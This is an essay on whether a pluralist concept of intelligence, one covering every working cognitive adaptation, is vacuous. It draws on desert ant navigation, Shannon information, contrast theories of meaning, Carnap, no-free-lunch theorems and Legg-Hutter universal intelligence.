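# Does a concept of intelligence that covers every working cognitive adaptation explain anything?

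## The charge and the two conceptions of intelligence behind it

Intelligence usually means whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine solve problems and cope with its surroundings. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and many of them mention adaptation to the environment. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, thinks adaptation to the environment is the one element that almost all definitions share.

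Definitions of this kind are broad. Every living species copes with its surroundings well enough to survive, so if coping is all there is to intelligence, every species has it, and calling one of them intelligent conveys no information. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) of the University of Copenhagen argue that a concept which applies to everything explains nothing. This objection is the vacuity charge. They think it follows from one of two rival conceptions of intelligence, and it leads them to suggest that people who study the risks of AI should look at other properties instead. The paper was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in a special track on making AI systems do what people intend.

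### Realism and pluralism

Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is one universal capacity by which we can compare all systems. Oldenburg and colleagues break this view into three claims: a single computational process makes up intelligence wherever it occurs, scientists can discover this process, and they can then rank systems by how closely each one approximates it. A dolphin, a human and a computer program would be better or worse versions of the same thing, much as different computers can run the same sorting procedure at different speeds. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments falls on the realist side.

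The name "realism" is a little misleading. In philosophy, a realist about something believes that it exists, and a person could believe that intelligence exists and comes in many kinds. Oldenburg and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have joined two separable beliefs, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing, because they think the two go together in AI research. So a pluralist in their sense can still believe that intelligence is real. This matters because the charge is an attempt to get from "there are many intelligences" to "the word picks out nothing useful", which is a different claim.

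Intelligence pluralists deny all three realist claims. They believe that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, and that one can understand each process only within the ecological and evolutionary setting in which it arose, because the setting is part of what the process is. They conclude that comparing the intelligence of different systems is either impossible or meaningless, since a fair comparison would have to account for the exact pairing of an agent with its environment, and that would leave nothing to compare the agent with except itself.

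Pluralists accept that equations can describe both an ant's route home and a person's plans. They deny only that the two sets of equations reduce to a single framework.

Few researchers hold either conception in full, and Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum between them. The middle column of their rubric for placing researchers on this spectrum describes people who won't say that X is more intelligent than Y but will say that X is more intelligent at some task. A researcher can also mix claims from the two conceptions. She might believe that one process underlies all intelligence but still test systems domain by domain, because nobody has a workable universal test. Or she might believe in many incommensurable intelligences and try to break each down into its component algorithms.

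Real positions are mixed, as a public quarrel from December 2025 shows. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialized. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but held that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

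LeCun sounds like the pluralist in this exchange, but on the same podcast he gave a one-process account of intelligence, reducing it to predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), urge the field to give up generality for specialization. But the goal they propose is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which presupposes that we can compare the two. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI progresses along a line and expect superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side in one system. Even so, they allow that a system that fails at something obvious may have outstanding general intelligence.

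The vacuity charge applies to someone who accepts more or less all of the pluralist package, especially the part about comparison, so none of these people is an easy target for it.

### The desert ant

Oldenburg and colleagues use the desert ant as their main example for pluralism. Desert ants forage on nearly featureless ground and find their way back by path integration, keeping a running record of the direction and distance of the starting point. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe how *Cataglyphis* ants get direction from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from the flow of the visual scene and a kind of step counting. The ants combine these into a "home vector" that always points to the nest.

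*Cataglyphis fortis*, the species that lives on the North African salt pans, relies on this record so heavily that its behavior can look absurd. If experimenters pick up an ant at a food site and put it down at its own nest entrance, it does not go in, despite the smell of the nest and its nestmates. It hurries off in the direction that would have led from the food to the nest.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that this method would be catastrophic in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and an animal does better by steering from landmarks. Each method is best in its own environment. They think this leaves the realist with two bad options: either no universal optimum exists, or the optimum depends on context and so isn't universal.

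In the paper, realists reply that although ants and humans navigate differently, both are finding approximate solutions to the same abstract problem of planning the best path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human analysts apply to the behavior afterwards. The paper describes the ant as following chemical gradients, a behavior that happened to succeed in evolution. Pluralists conclude that different agents in different environments face different problems, so there is no shared problem on which to compare their methods.

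The biology supports the pluralist less than the paper suggests, because the remark about chemical gradients does not fit the ant in the example. Jiang and Knaden (2026) point out in *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* that *Cataglyphis* ants do not use pheromone trails. These ants rely mainly on a sun compass and a step counter, with learned sights and smells as a supplement. This matters because it is fairly easy to believe that an animal drifting along a scent gradient has a navigation problem only from the observer's point of view, but harder to believe this of an animal that can work out a shortcut.

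Voegeli and colleagues found that desert ants can. They trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, 4.5 and 5.7 meters from the channel entrances and 45 degrees apart. The channel walls hid the landscape. Then they removed the food and opened a new channel that ran from one feeder site toward the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side of the second feeder, and the ants' searching shifted toward its location. Among ants that had known only one feeder, eight made their first turn on one side and nine on the other.

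The forest half of the example also needs correcting, because ants in landmark-rich places have path integration too but rely on it less. When experimenters move homing ants to unfamiliar ground, North African ants run nearly 90% of the home vector before they start to search, ants in semi-arid central Australia run about 40%, and ants in landmark-dense parts of French Guiana run only about 50 centimeters. Cheung, Hiby and Narendra (2012), in *Ant Navigation*, asked whether one account of optimal behavior could explain why ants stop early. They assumed that an ant knows a straight route out from its nest and that a point takes more effort to search for the farther away it is. If so, the search takes the least effort when the ant begins it level with the middle of the familiar route, whatever search method it uses. An ant that knows only the last stretch before the nest should therefore run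 most of its vector before searching, while an ant that knows the whole way should stop much sooner. Cheung and colleagues conclude that species from different habitats seem to have adapted the same set of navigation methods to the information available where they live.

That is close to the realist's claim that there is one problem, whose solutions vary with the circumstances. A pluralist can still object that an analyst wrote down the optimality model. The disagreement is then about whether the model corresponds to a real category in nature, and it is not obvious that either side can settle this by accusing the other of an error about what exists. Boyle (2024), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, proposes that we read questions about whether animals share a human capacity as questions about natural kinds, and treats them as substantive empirical questions.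 Oldenburg and colleagues cite Boyle on this point. On that reading, whether ants and people both do path planning is a question we can investigate. Path integration, at least, is widespread among animals, including humans.

The realist's gain is limited, because a shared problem of getting home does not establish that a single process underlies getting home, playing chess and managing the politics of an elephant herd. A pluralist could accept everything said about the ants and still refuse to rank an ant against an elephant.

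### The charge in six steps

If the pluralist's answer about the ant holds for every creature, then each has its own problems and its own standard of success. The charge builds on this claim in the following steps.

1. We may judge cognitive systems only in their own contexts.
2. Intelligence is then any cognitive strategy that enables successful adaptation to the environment.
3. Every surviving species has such a strategy.
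4. So the concept of intelligence applies to all of them.
5. A concept that applies to everything explains nothing.
6. So the concept of intelligence is vacuous, and the analysis of AI risk should use other properties.

Oldenburg and colleagues present this as a consequence of pluralism. They do not say that pluralism is true, and they state in their conclusion that they are not trying to resolve the debate between the two camps. On their account, a pluralist who accepts every step of the argument should stop using the word "intelligence" for serious work. A realist can use the same steps to argue that, since the concept plainly does explain something, one of the pluralist's starting points must be wrong.

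Their text introduces the definition in premise 2 only conditionally, with an "if". Premise 1 does not entail it, since a rule that we must judge a creature in its own setting does not specify what we should judge it for. Some people do hold this definition, or something very close to it. The plant biologist Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defines intelligence as behavior that varies adaptively during the lifetime of the individual. He counts a zebra running from a lion as intelligent, and also an amoeba that eats a cyst and rejects a grain of sand of the same size. He accepts the consequence in premise 4, writing that "Life itself is intelligent", but he does not accept that this makes the word useless, and he goes on using it to describe how plants respond to drought and shade.

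Trewavas cites Sternberg in support because Sternberg also thinks that real intelligence is adaptive. But Sternberg recognizes an implication of premise 2 and avoids it. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, he notes, yet nobody would put them among the more intelligent species. He therefore widens "adaptation" to include changing one's environment and finding new ones, which cockroaches do only to a small extent. So one can start from adaptation, as pluralists do, without counting "any cognitive adaptation that works" as intelligence.

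Oldenburg and colleagues themselves depart somewhat from this standard when they discuss risk later in the paper. They attribute to pluralists the view that current AI systems already show intelligence within particular domains, and they gloss "intelligence" as "high sophistication", which is more demanding than working well enough to survive.

They spend little space on the second half of premise 6. One sentence lists three properties that they think would be more useful: danger to other agents, efficiency given the environment and the agent's features, and innovativeness compared with other agents. They add that all three are relational, meaning that each property holds only with respect to a specific set of species. They don't define the properties or give a worked example. Their discussion of AI risk contrasts worries about superintelligence with worries about harms such as biased algorithms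 and lost jobs, but it doesn't use the three properties to assess either.

The argument's scope also shifts between premises 4 and 5. Oldenburg and colleagues begin with "any species" that has survived evolutionary pressures. A sentence later they write "most surviving biological systems", which already allows for exceptions. They then invoke a principle about a concept that applies to "everything". But surviving species are not everything, since they don't include rocks, rivers or AI systems. AI systems have not survived any natural selection, and they are the reason for raising the question in a paper on AI risk.

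## What makes a concept vacuous

Premise 5, that a concept which applies to everything explains nothing, sounds like common sense, and Oldenburg and colleagues don't argue for it. They observe that "intelligence" would lose its "discriminatory power" under pluralism and conclude almost at once that it would explain nothing. But failing to discriminate and failing to explain are different faults, and people who call a concept vacuous can mean at least four things.

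A concept can be vacuous because it draws no distinction within its comparison class, the set of systems we want to use it to distinguish. "Has a backbone" separates a trout from a squid but not from a heron.

A concept can also be vacuous because statements using it are true by definition. If intelligence is whatever lets a species survive, then "surviving species are intelligent" only restates the definition and gives no information about any species. Biologists have had to answer the same complaint about fitness.

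People can also call a concept vacuous because it identifies no cause. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This only renames the effect it is supposed to explain. "The crow got the food because it had a cognitive strategy that works" has much the same fault.

Or they can mean that the concept allows no ranking, so that nobody can say one thing has more of it than another.

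A concept can be open to one of these complaints but not another. No prime number is more prime than another, but "prime" separates 7 from 8, and mathematicians prove theorems with it. "Born on a Tuesday" divides people into two groups, but being born on a Tuesday causes almost nothing. "Bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition, but "bachelor" still picks out some men and not others. A concept that applies to everything is open to the complaint that it draws no distinctions, and premise 5 assumes that such a concept also fails to explain anything.

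### How much a yes-or-no label tells us

We can make the complaint about distinctions exact with a formula from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Suppose a yes-or-no label is true of a share p of the comparison class. Someone picks a member at random and tells us whether the label applies. On average we learn this many bits:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A bit is how much we learn from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The formula weights the surprise of each answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, by how often we get that answer.

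If the label is true of half the class, each answer gives 1 bit of information, so H(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. If it is true of 98% of the class, a "yes" gives only 0.029 bits and a "no" gives 5.64 bits. Only one answer in fifty is "no", so the average is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits. If the label is true of the whole class, we know the answer before we ask, so H(1) = 0.

The difference between 98% and 100% matters because Oldenburg and colleagues sometimes say that all surviving species are intelligent and sometimes that most are. If only most are, the label is weak but not vacuous, and a species that lacked intelligence would be a remarkable find.

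The result also depends as much on the class of things we consider as on the label. By premise 3, every surviving species has a working cognitive adaptation, so the label carries 0 bits among surviving species. If we add an equal number of rocks to the class, the label carries 1 bit, although its meaning hasn't changed. Saying that a label "applies to everything" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the class.

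A label with a high H can still explain nothing. If we tossed a coin for every species and wrote the result next to its name, the label would carry 1 bit and be useless to a biologist. But H is the most information a label can give us about any other trait, such as whether a species uses tools. So a label true of 98% of species gives us at most 0.14 bits about tool use, and a label true of all species gives us none.

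### Whether a word needs a contrast

Premise 5 resembles an older principle about meaning that was popular among English-speaking philosophers in the mid-twentieth century. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, calls it the polar principle and quotes an early statement of it by Norman Malcolm. Malcolm noticed that words such as "vague" and "clear" work in pairs. If a philosopher convinced everyone that all words are really vague, "vague" would no longer contrast with anything. Malcolm thought the philosopher would have achieved nothing, because people would drop "vague" as useless and have to invent a new pair of words for the difference they used to mark with "vague" and "clear".

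Ernest Gellner, a Czech anthropologist, called this the contrast theory of meaning and attacked it in *Words and Things* (1959), a polemic against ordinary language philosophy, which approached philosophical problems by studying how people normally use words. *The Strange Death of Ordinary Language Philosophy* (Uschanov, 2001) summarizes the theory as requiring a meaningful term to have both a possible example and a possible counterexample. *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'* (cherryorchard, 2024), an online forum post, transcribes Gellner's account of how philosophers supposedly break this rule by making the criteria for a word so severe that nothing can meet them, or so loose that everything must. The vacuity charge is that pluralists' criteria are too loose. H(p) is zero in both cases, at p = 0 when nothing meets the criteria and at p = 1 when everything does.

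Gellner thought the theory failed its own test, because if all words work by contrast, "contrast" itself has nothing to contrast with. cherryorchard fairly replies that a theory about how words work needs only some things that aren't words, such as pictures. Gellner has a better objection in a joke he took from George Santayana. Very poor Spanish peasants eat nothing but lentils, so by the theory's logic they must eat nothing at all, because their diet offers no contrast to lentils. Yet if they all had the same vitamin deficiency, the lentils might well be the reason.

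A reply in the same thread quotes another of Gellner's examples, which shows that a concept can have a clear contrast and still be a bad one. People who distinguish good witches from bad witches have a clear contrast, but they would do better to ignore it and deny that there are any witches.

Uschanov thinks Gellner's *Words and Things* is a very bad book that consists mostly of caricatures, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle refused to let the journal *Mind* review it because it was so abusive. But Gellner didn't make up the contrast principle. Three years earlier, Grant had found it, or something close to it, in Malcolm, Ryle and Isaiah Berlin, and he criticized it more carefully than Gellner did.

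Grant points out that a word that covers a whole class can keep its contrast outside that class. Even if all words are vague, we can still talk about the vague outline of a figure or the clear water in a brook. He thinks such a generalization is legitimate if the whole class really does resemble the other things we apply the word to. If people accepted Trewavas's claim that life itself is intelligent, they would still distinguish intelligent plans from stupid ones, so the word would keep a contrast. The claim then amounts to saying that an amoeba that rejects a grain of sand resembles a person making a sensible choice in some way that matters. That may be a poor analogy, but we can argue about it, so the claim isn't empty.

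Grant also imagines art historians discovering that Vermeer painted none of the pictures that carry his name. "All Vermeers are false" would then be true and major news, although the contrast principle implies that it would be meaningless, because "genuine Vermeer" would apply to nothing. In another of his examples, the only surfaces in the world are flat or concave. The inhabitants could use "concave" for exactly the surfaces that we call concave, even though they had never seen a convex one. So even if a word needs some contrast, it doesn't need any particular one.

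He concedes only that "Everything is material" is meaningless in the ordinary sense of "material", because nothing remains for the word to contrast with. He adds that very little follows from this. Someone who asserts the sentence may mean that the laws of psychology are special cases of the laws of physics and chemistry, and scientists might one day show that to be true.

Still, the contrast principle is about meaning, while premise 5 is about explanation. "Born on a Tuesday" is meaningful but explains almost nothing. Grant therefore removes one reason to believe premise 5 but doesn't show that it is false. To show that, we need a concept that applies to every member of a class and still explains something.

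### Mass and common ancestry

Every material body has mass, so among material bodies the label "has mass" carries 0 bits of information. But mass explains much about how bodies move. A force of 10 newtons accelerates a 1-kilogram body at 10 meters per second squared and a 5-kilogram body at only 2, because acceleration is force divided by mass. The difference in how much mass the bodies have explains the difference in their motion.

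Common ancestry is different because the yes-or-no fact itself explains something. All known living things descend from a shared ancestor, which explains why nearly all of them use the same genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate DNA into proteins. If life had started several times independently, we would expect to find several codes. The explanation relies on a contrast with a history that didn't happen, so it works even if every living thing has the common ancestor.

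A defender of the charge could say that some contrast remains in both cases, with a heavier body or with a different history. That seems right. But premise 5 has no such qualification in it, and without one it is false. A weaker premise survives:

*A yes-or-no concept that is true of a whole class cannot explain differences within that class.*

The ceiling set by H(p) supports this, since a label that carries 0 bits in a class gives no information about which members have some further trait. Oxygen, for example, belongs in a full account of why a match burned, but if there was oxygen around every match in the box, it can't explain why one lit and the next didn't. Similarly, owls and moles share an ancestor, so their common ancestry doesn't explain why owls fly and moles dig.

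The repaired premise supports a narrower conclusion. If intelligence is any working cognitive adaptation, calling humans intelligent can't explain why they build telescopes and ants don't. This may be most of what Oldenburg and colleagues need, because people who assess AI risk usually want to know why one system is more dangerous than another. But the concept may still help explain how species differ from rocks.

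Universality alone also doesn't prevent the concept from explaining something all surviving species share, as common ancestry does. But it seems unlikely to do so. Common ancestry involves a particular ancestor, whose existence wasn't inevitable, and a mechanism, inheritance, that passed its traits down. "Some cognitive strategy that works" identifies no particular strategy and no mechanism. Under this definition, all that surviving species share is that they coped, which is already part of the definition. So the concept supplies no cause, and the statements it produces are close to true by definition. It would have both faults even if it covered only half of all species.

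### Classes, comparisons and quantities

Mass can explain differences because it comes in amounts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap divided scientific concepts into three sorts, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies this division to intelligence. Classificatory concepts sort things into classes, such as metal and non-metal, or intelligent and not intelligent. Comparative concepts put things in order, as "warmer" and "more intelligent" do. Quantitative concepts assign numbers, as mass, temperature and IQ do.

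Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state many general laws. Temperature is the standard example because it appears in so many of them. Chen follows Carnap in holding that quantitative concepts are generally the most fruitful and classificatory concepts the least.

Fruitfulness is one of four tests that Carnap proposed for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should also be exact, fairly similar to the old one, and as simple as the other three requirements permit. It can be less similar to the old concept if that makes it more fruitful. For example, the everyday concept of fish once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that excludes them because it was more useful for zoology. Carnap thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not correct or incorrect.

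By these tests, "any cognitive adaptation that works" does well only on simplicity. It isn't very exact until someone specifies how well a strategy has to work and for how long. It isn't very similar to the everyday concept either, as Sternberg's cockroaches show. It also does badly on fruitfulness, because it puts all surviving species in one class.

Putting numbers on a concept isn't enough to make it fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exactly described test, but gave the concept up when they didn't find the laws they had hoped would connect the scores with other things. Chen has a similar worry about using IQ to compare people with AI systems. Among humans, IQ scores correlate with school achievement. But researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and a model's training data may contain material close to the test it takes.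 A high score may then be weak evidence of what the system can do elsewhere. Chen therefore asks for tests on which better performers are also likely, other things being equal, to do better in similar real situations.

So a graded concept of intelligence can escape the repaired premise only if its grades correlate with something beyond the test that produced them and measure something other than the outcome we want to explain. If a species counts as more intelligent the better it survives, then "more intelligent species survive better" is true by definition, however precise the scores are.

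### Whether pluralists can use the escape

Legg and Hutter's measure shows what a graded concept looks like and why pluralists won't accept it. Oldenburg and colleagues write it as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

where π is the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. V_μ^π is how well that policy can be expected to do in environment μ, w_μ is the weight of that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. Every agent gets a score, just as every body has a mass, and the scores can differ.

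In an invented case, an ant scores 0.9 on a salt pan and 0.1 in a forest, and a mouse scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the ant's total is 0.5 and the mouse's is 0.6, so the mouse is more intelligent. If the salt pan has a weight of 0.8 and the forest 0.2, the ant gets 0.74 and the mouse 0.54, so the ant is more intelligent. A realist has to defend some choice of weights. A pluralist who rejects all comparison between systems thinks no choice is defensible, and so can't answer the charge of vacuity by saying that some systems have more intelligence than others.

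Pluralists could limit comparisons to a single setting. Two ants from the same nest on the same salt pan face much the same conditions, so the pluralist's reason for refusing to compare an ant with an elephant hardly applies to them. A graded concept of intelligence might then explain why one ant gets home sooner than the other. This use is real but small, and it doesn't extend to comparisons between people and AI systems.

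A better option is to sort cases into kinds without ranking them. Everyone has a blood type, so "has a blood type" carries 0 bits among people. No type ranks above the others, but a person's type helps explain why one transfusion is safe and another is dangerous. For any number of kinds, H is the sum of −p log2 p over all of them, so four equally common kinds would give 2 bits. A concept that doesn't rank its cases can therefore still help explain the differences between them, and the lack of a ranking doesn't make it vacuous.

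Pluralists already have kinds like this. Oldenburg and colleagues mention Clark's nutcrackers, which remember where they stored thousands of seeds, and other birds that find their way by quite different methods. The kind of memory a bird has may explain how it survives the winter, whether or not anyone can rank nutcrackers against ants.

Carnap's treatment of probability is a precedent. As Chen recounts, Carnap found that people used "probability" for both the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run relative frequency of an event. He argued that no broader concept covers the two. He thought people should make clear which one they meant, but he didn't conclude that probability was vacuous.

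The strictest pluralists can't go even this far, because a useful kind needs more than one member. If no two species ever face the same problem, each species is its own kind, and the label carries as much information as possible, which is 10 bits for 1,024 species. But the label works like a proper name. We learn nothing about other species from knowing one species' kind, so the label supports no general laws and fails Carnap's test of fruitfulness.

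Pluralists who do allow species to share kinds of intelligence still have to say what makes each kind a form of intelligence. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo demands that an account of intelligence pick out something distinctive, and saying that a cognitive adaptation works doesn't do that. A biologist can explain how a nutcracker finds its seeds by describing its spatial memory, and how a desert ant gets home by describing path integration. If "intelligent" means only that these methods work, the word adds nothing to either explanation.

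## Why success in one's own environment is too easy a test

Every surviving species is intelligent under premises 2 to 4 of the charge, because each has a cognitive strategy that works in its own environment. The difficulty of this test depends on how we decide what a creature's task is. If we infer the task from what the creature does, everything succeeds at its task, including things with no mind.

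### Every policy is the best one for some task

Every policy is optimal for at least one task. For any policy, we can define a task that gives the agent 1 point in each situation for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 points for doing anything else. An agent that follows the policy always gets the maximum score, so no other policy can do better.

The proof does not require the policy to be sensible. It works for a chess champion, for a man who keeps walking into walls, and for a stone, if we say its policy is to always do nothing.

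Suppose two situations, light and dark, occur equally often, and two actions are possible, stay and go. That makes four policies, each written as a pair with the action in the light first and the action in the dark second. There are also four tasks, each fitting one policy. The scores are percentages.

| Policy | Task "stay, stay" | Task "stay, go" | Task "go, stay" | Task "go, go" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
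| stay, stay | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| stay, go | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| go, stay | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| go, go | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

A cockroach that runs when the light comes on and keeps still in the dark has the policy "go, stay". It is perfect at one task, fails completely at the opposite task, and averages 50% across all possible tasks, the same as tossing a coin. With ten situations there would be 2^10 = 1,024 policies and as many tasks, and each policy would still be perfect at its own task and average 50% overall.

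So we can't tell these policies apart by asking whether each does well at its own task or by averaging over all possible tasks. To rank them, we have to choose a task or decide that some tasks count for more than others. We also need a reason for that choice besides the success of a certain policy.

Some pluralist beliefs come close to the proof. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute to pluralists the assumption that "every form of behavior is a way of solving some problem" for some type of agent in some type of environment. Unless we restrict what counts as a problem, the stone's behavior solves one too. And if each agent has its own problem, which its behavior helps to define, the agent can hardly fail to solve that problem.

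When experimenters put a desert ant down at its own nest entrance, it runs away. If we infer its task from this behavior, the task is to run out the home vector, and the ant does this very well. If the task is to get home, the ant fails. Biologists have a reason to prefer the second description, because an ant that doesn't get home brings its colony no food.

Pluralists can therefore answer the proof by saying that a creature's task is set by what it needs to survive and reproduce. This excludes the stone and means that the displaced ant has made a mistake. But it also gives every species the same goal, even if they reach it by very different means, so pluralists who give this answer can no longer say that ants and people have no problem in common.

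Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, draws a similar line for single actions. Pressing a light switch is intelligent if you do it to turn on the light, but not if you lean against the wall and press it by accident. He also thinks we can compare the intelligence of two behaviors only if they share a goal, as when we call one ancient technique for making stone flakes more intelligent than another. He rejects premise 2, arguing that intelligence and adaptability are not synonyms and that only a few adaptive behaviors are intelligent.

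### No free lunch

The equal averages in the table resemble a well-known result in computer science, the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. People often cite it as proof that general intelligence is impossible. The theorem concerns searches over a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from another finite set. A search algorithm picks a point, learns its value, uses what it has learned to pick another, and never revisits a point. We judge it by the values it has found after checking a fixed number of points, and ignore how much computing it did. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search algorithms perform the same if we average over every possible way of assigning values to points and count each way equally.

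A case with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements, and we may open two boxes. The first box we open contains a coin in four of the eight arrangements. Whatever we find, and whichever box we then choose, that box contains a coin in half of the remaining arrangements. So every method finds at least one coin in exactly six of the eight arrangements. A cleverer method doesn't help, because when all arrangements count equally, knowing what is in one box doesn't help us predict what is in another.

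Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives two surprising consequences of these theorems. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that always heads uphill is as good at finding the lowest point as one that heads downhill. Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several learning methods on data they haven't seen and keeping the best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst would work just as well.

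No scientist would keep the worst method, and Wolpert doesn't recommend it. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and says he isn't advocating it as a description of the world. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a uniform average gives the vast majority of the weight to problems that are close to random. An ant on a salt pan that random could not use the sun's direction at noon to predict its direction a minute later.

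Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the result holds for a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values among the points of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. Distances from a nest don't meet this condition, because neighboring spots are at similar distances and shuffling destroys that pattern. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that when the points are real numbers instead of a finite set, there is no such theorem except in a few extreme cases.

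But it would be a mistake to conclude that the theorem is irrelevant. Wolpert points out that knowing the world isn't uniform does not tell us which algorithm to use in it. His more general result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it meets. If P(f) is the probability of problem f, and D(f) is the chance that the algorithm reaches a certain level of performance on f, then its overall chance of reaching that level is

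Σ P(f) D(f)

where the sum runs over all problems. P(f) depends only on the world, and D(f) only on the algorithm.

This supports the moderate pluralist. No strategy is good regardless of what problems turn up, and the ant's method does depend on the salt pan for its success. But this does not support the pluralist who says that strategies can't be compared, because once we fix P(f), we can compare any two algorithms by calculating this sum for each.

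### The realist's weights

Realists need to say where such weights come from if they want one measure for all agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose the following version of the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in μ, used here as the measure of its expected success. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one millionth.

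An agent can excel at its own specialty and still score low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it plays only chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations, because that learner can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

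Legg and Hutter justify the weights they give environments by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 for the next one, and hardly anyone thinks that is the intelligent answer. They also say the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

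That reply is correct, but the choice of weights is still open to dispute. Wolpert says a similar argument just assumes a particular set of probabilities and then shows that some algorithms do better under them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

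Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to decide what counts as simple. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine, an idealized computer (a universal Turing machine) that can run any program. A new reference machine can still run the old programs with a translator in front of them, so no environment's complexity goes up by more than the translator's length. This fixed difference, which mathematicians usually treat as harmless, matters here because an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity. A 20-bit translator can therefore change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that a new reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machines were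 simple.

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine and that no real computer could run. They use a slightly wider class of environments and discount later rewards, so that scores lie between 0 and 1. They prove the following:

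- For any policy that a computer could carry out, and any margin of error, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum.
- For any reference machine and any margin, there is a version of AIXI, built for a different machine, that scores within that margin of the minimum.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to 0 as we like, while the best possible score is as close to 1 as we like.
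- If only a fixed number of steps count toward the score, there is a reference machine on which all policies get the same score.

We can illustrate the third result with an environment in which the first action decides everything. One action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the full reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it gets nothing. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong. To give a version of AIXI a low score, Leike and Hutter find out what it does first and make that action lead to hell.

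They prove the first result with a variation on this trick. They give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to a chosen policy, but punishes the first departure from it with hell. An AIXI built on such weights follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. The policy could be to do nothing. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers can reduce this problem by making the agent explore more.

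The proof about own tasks also reappears in Leike and Hutter's paper. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, not only sensible ones. Suppose a rival policy beats yours in some environment. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. Leike and Hutter then construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, rewards your action forever and gives the rival nothing. Your policy does better there, so the rival doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

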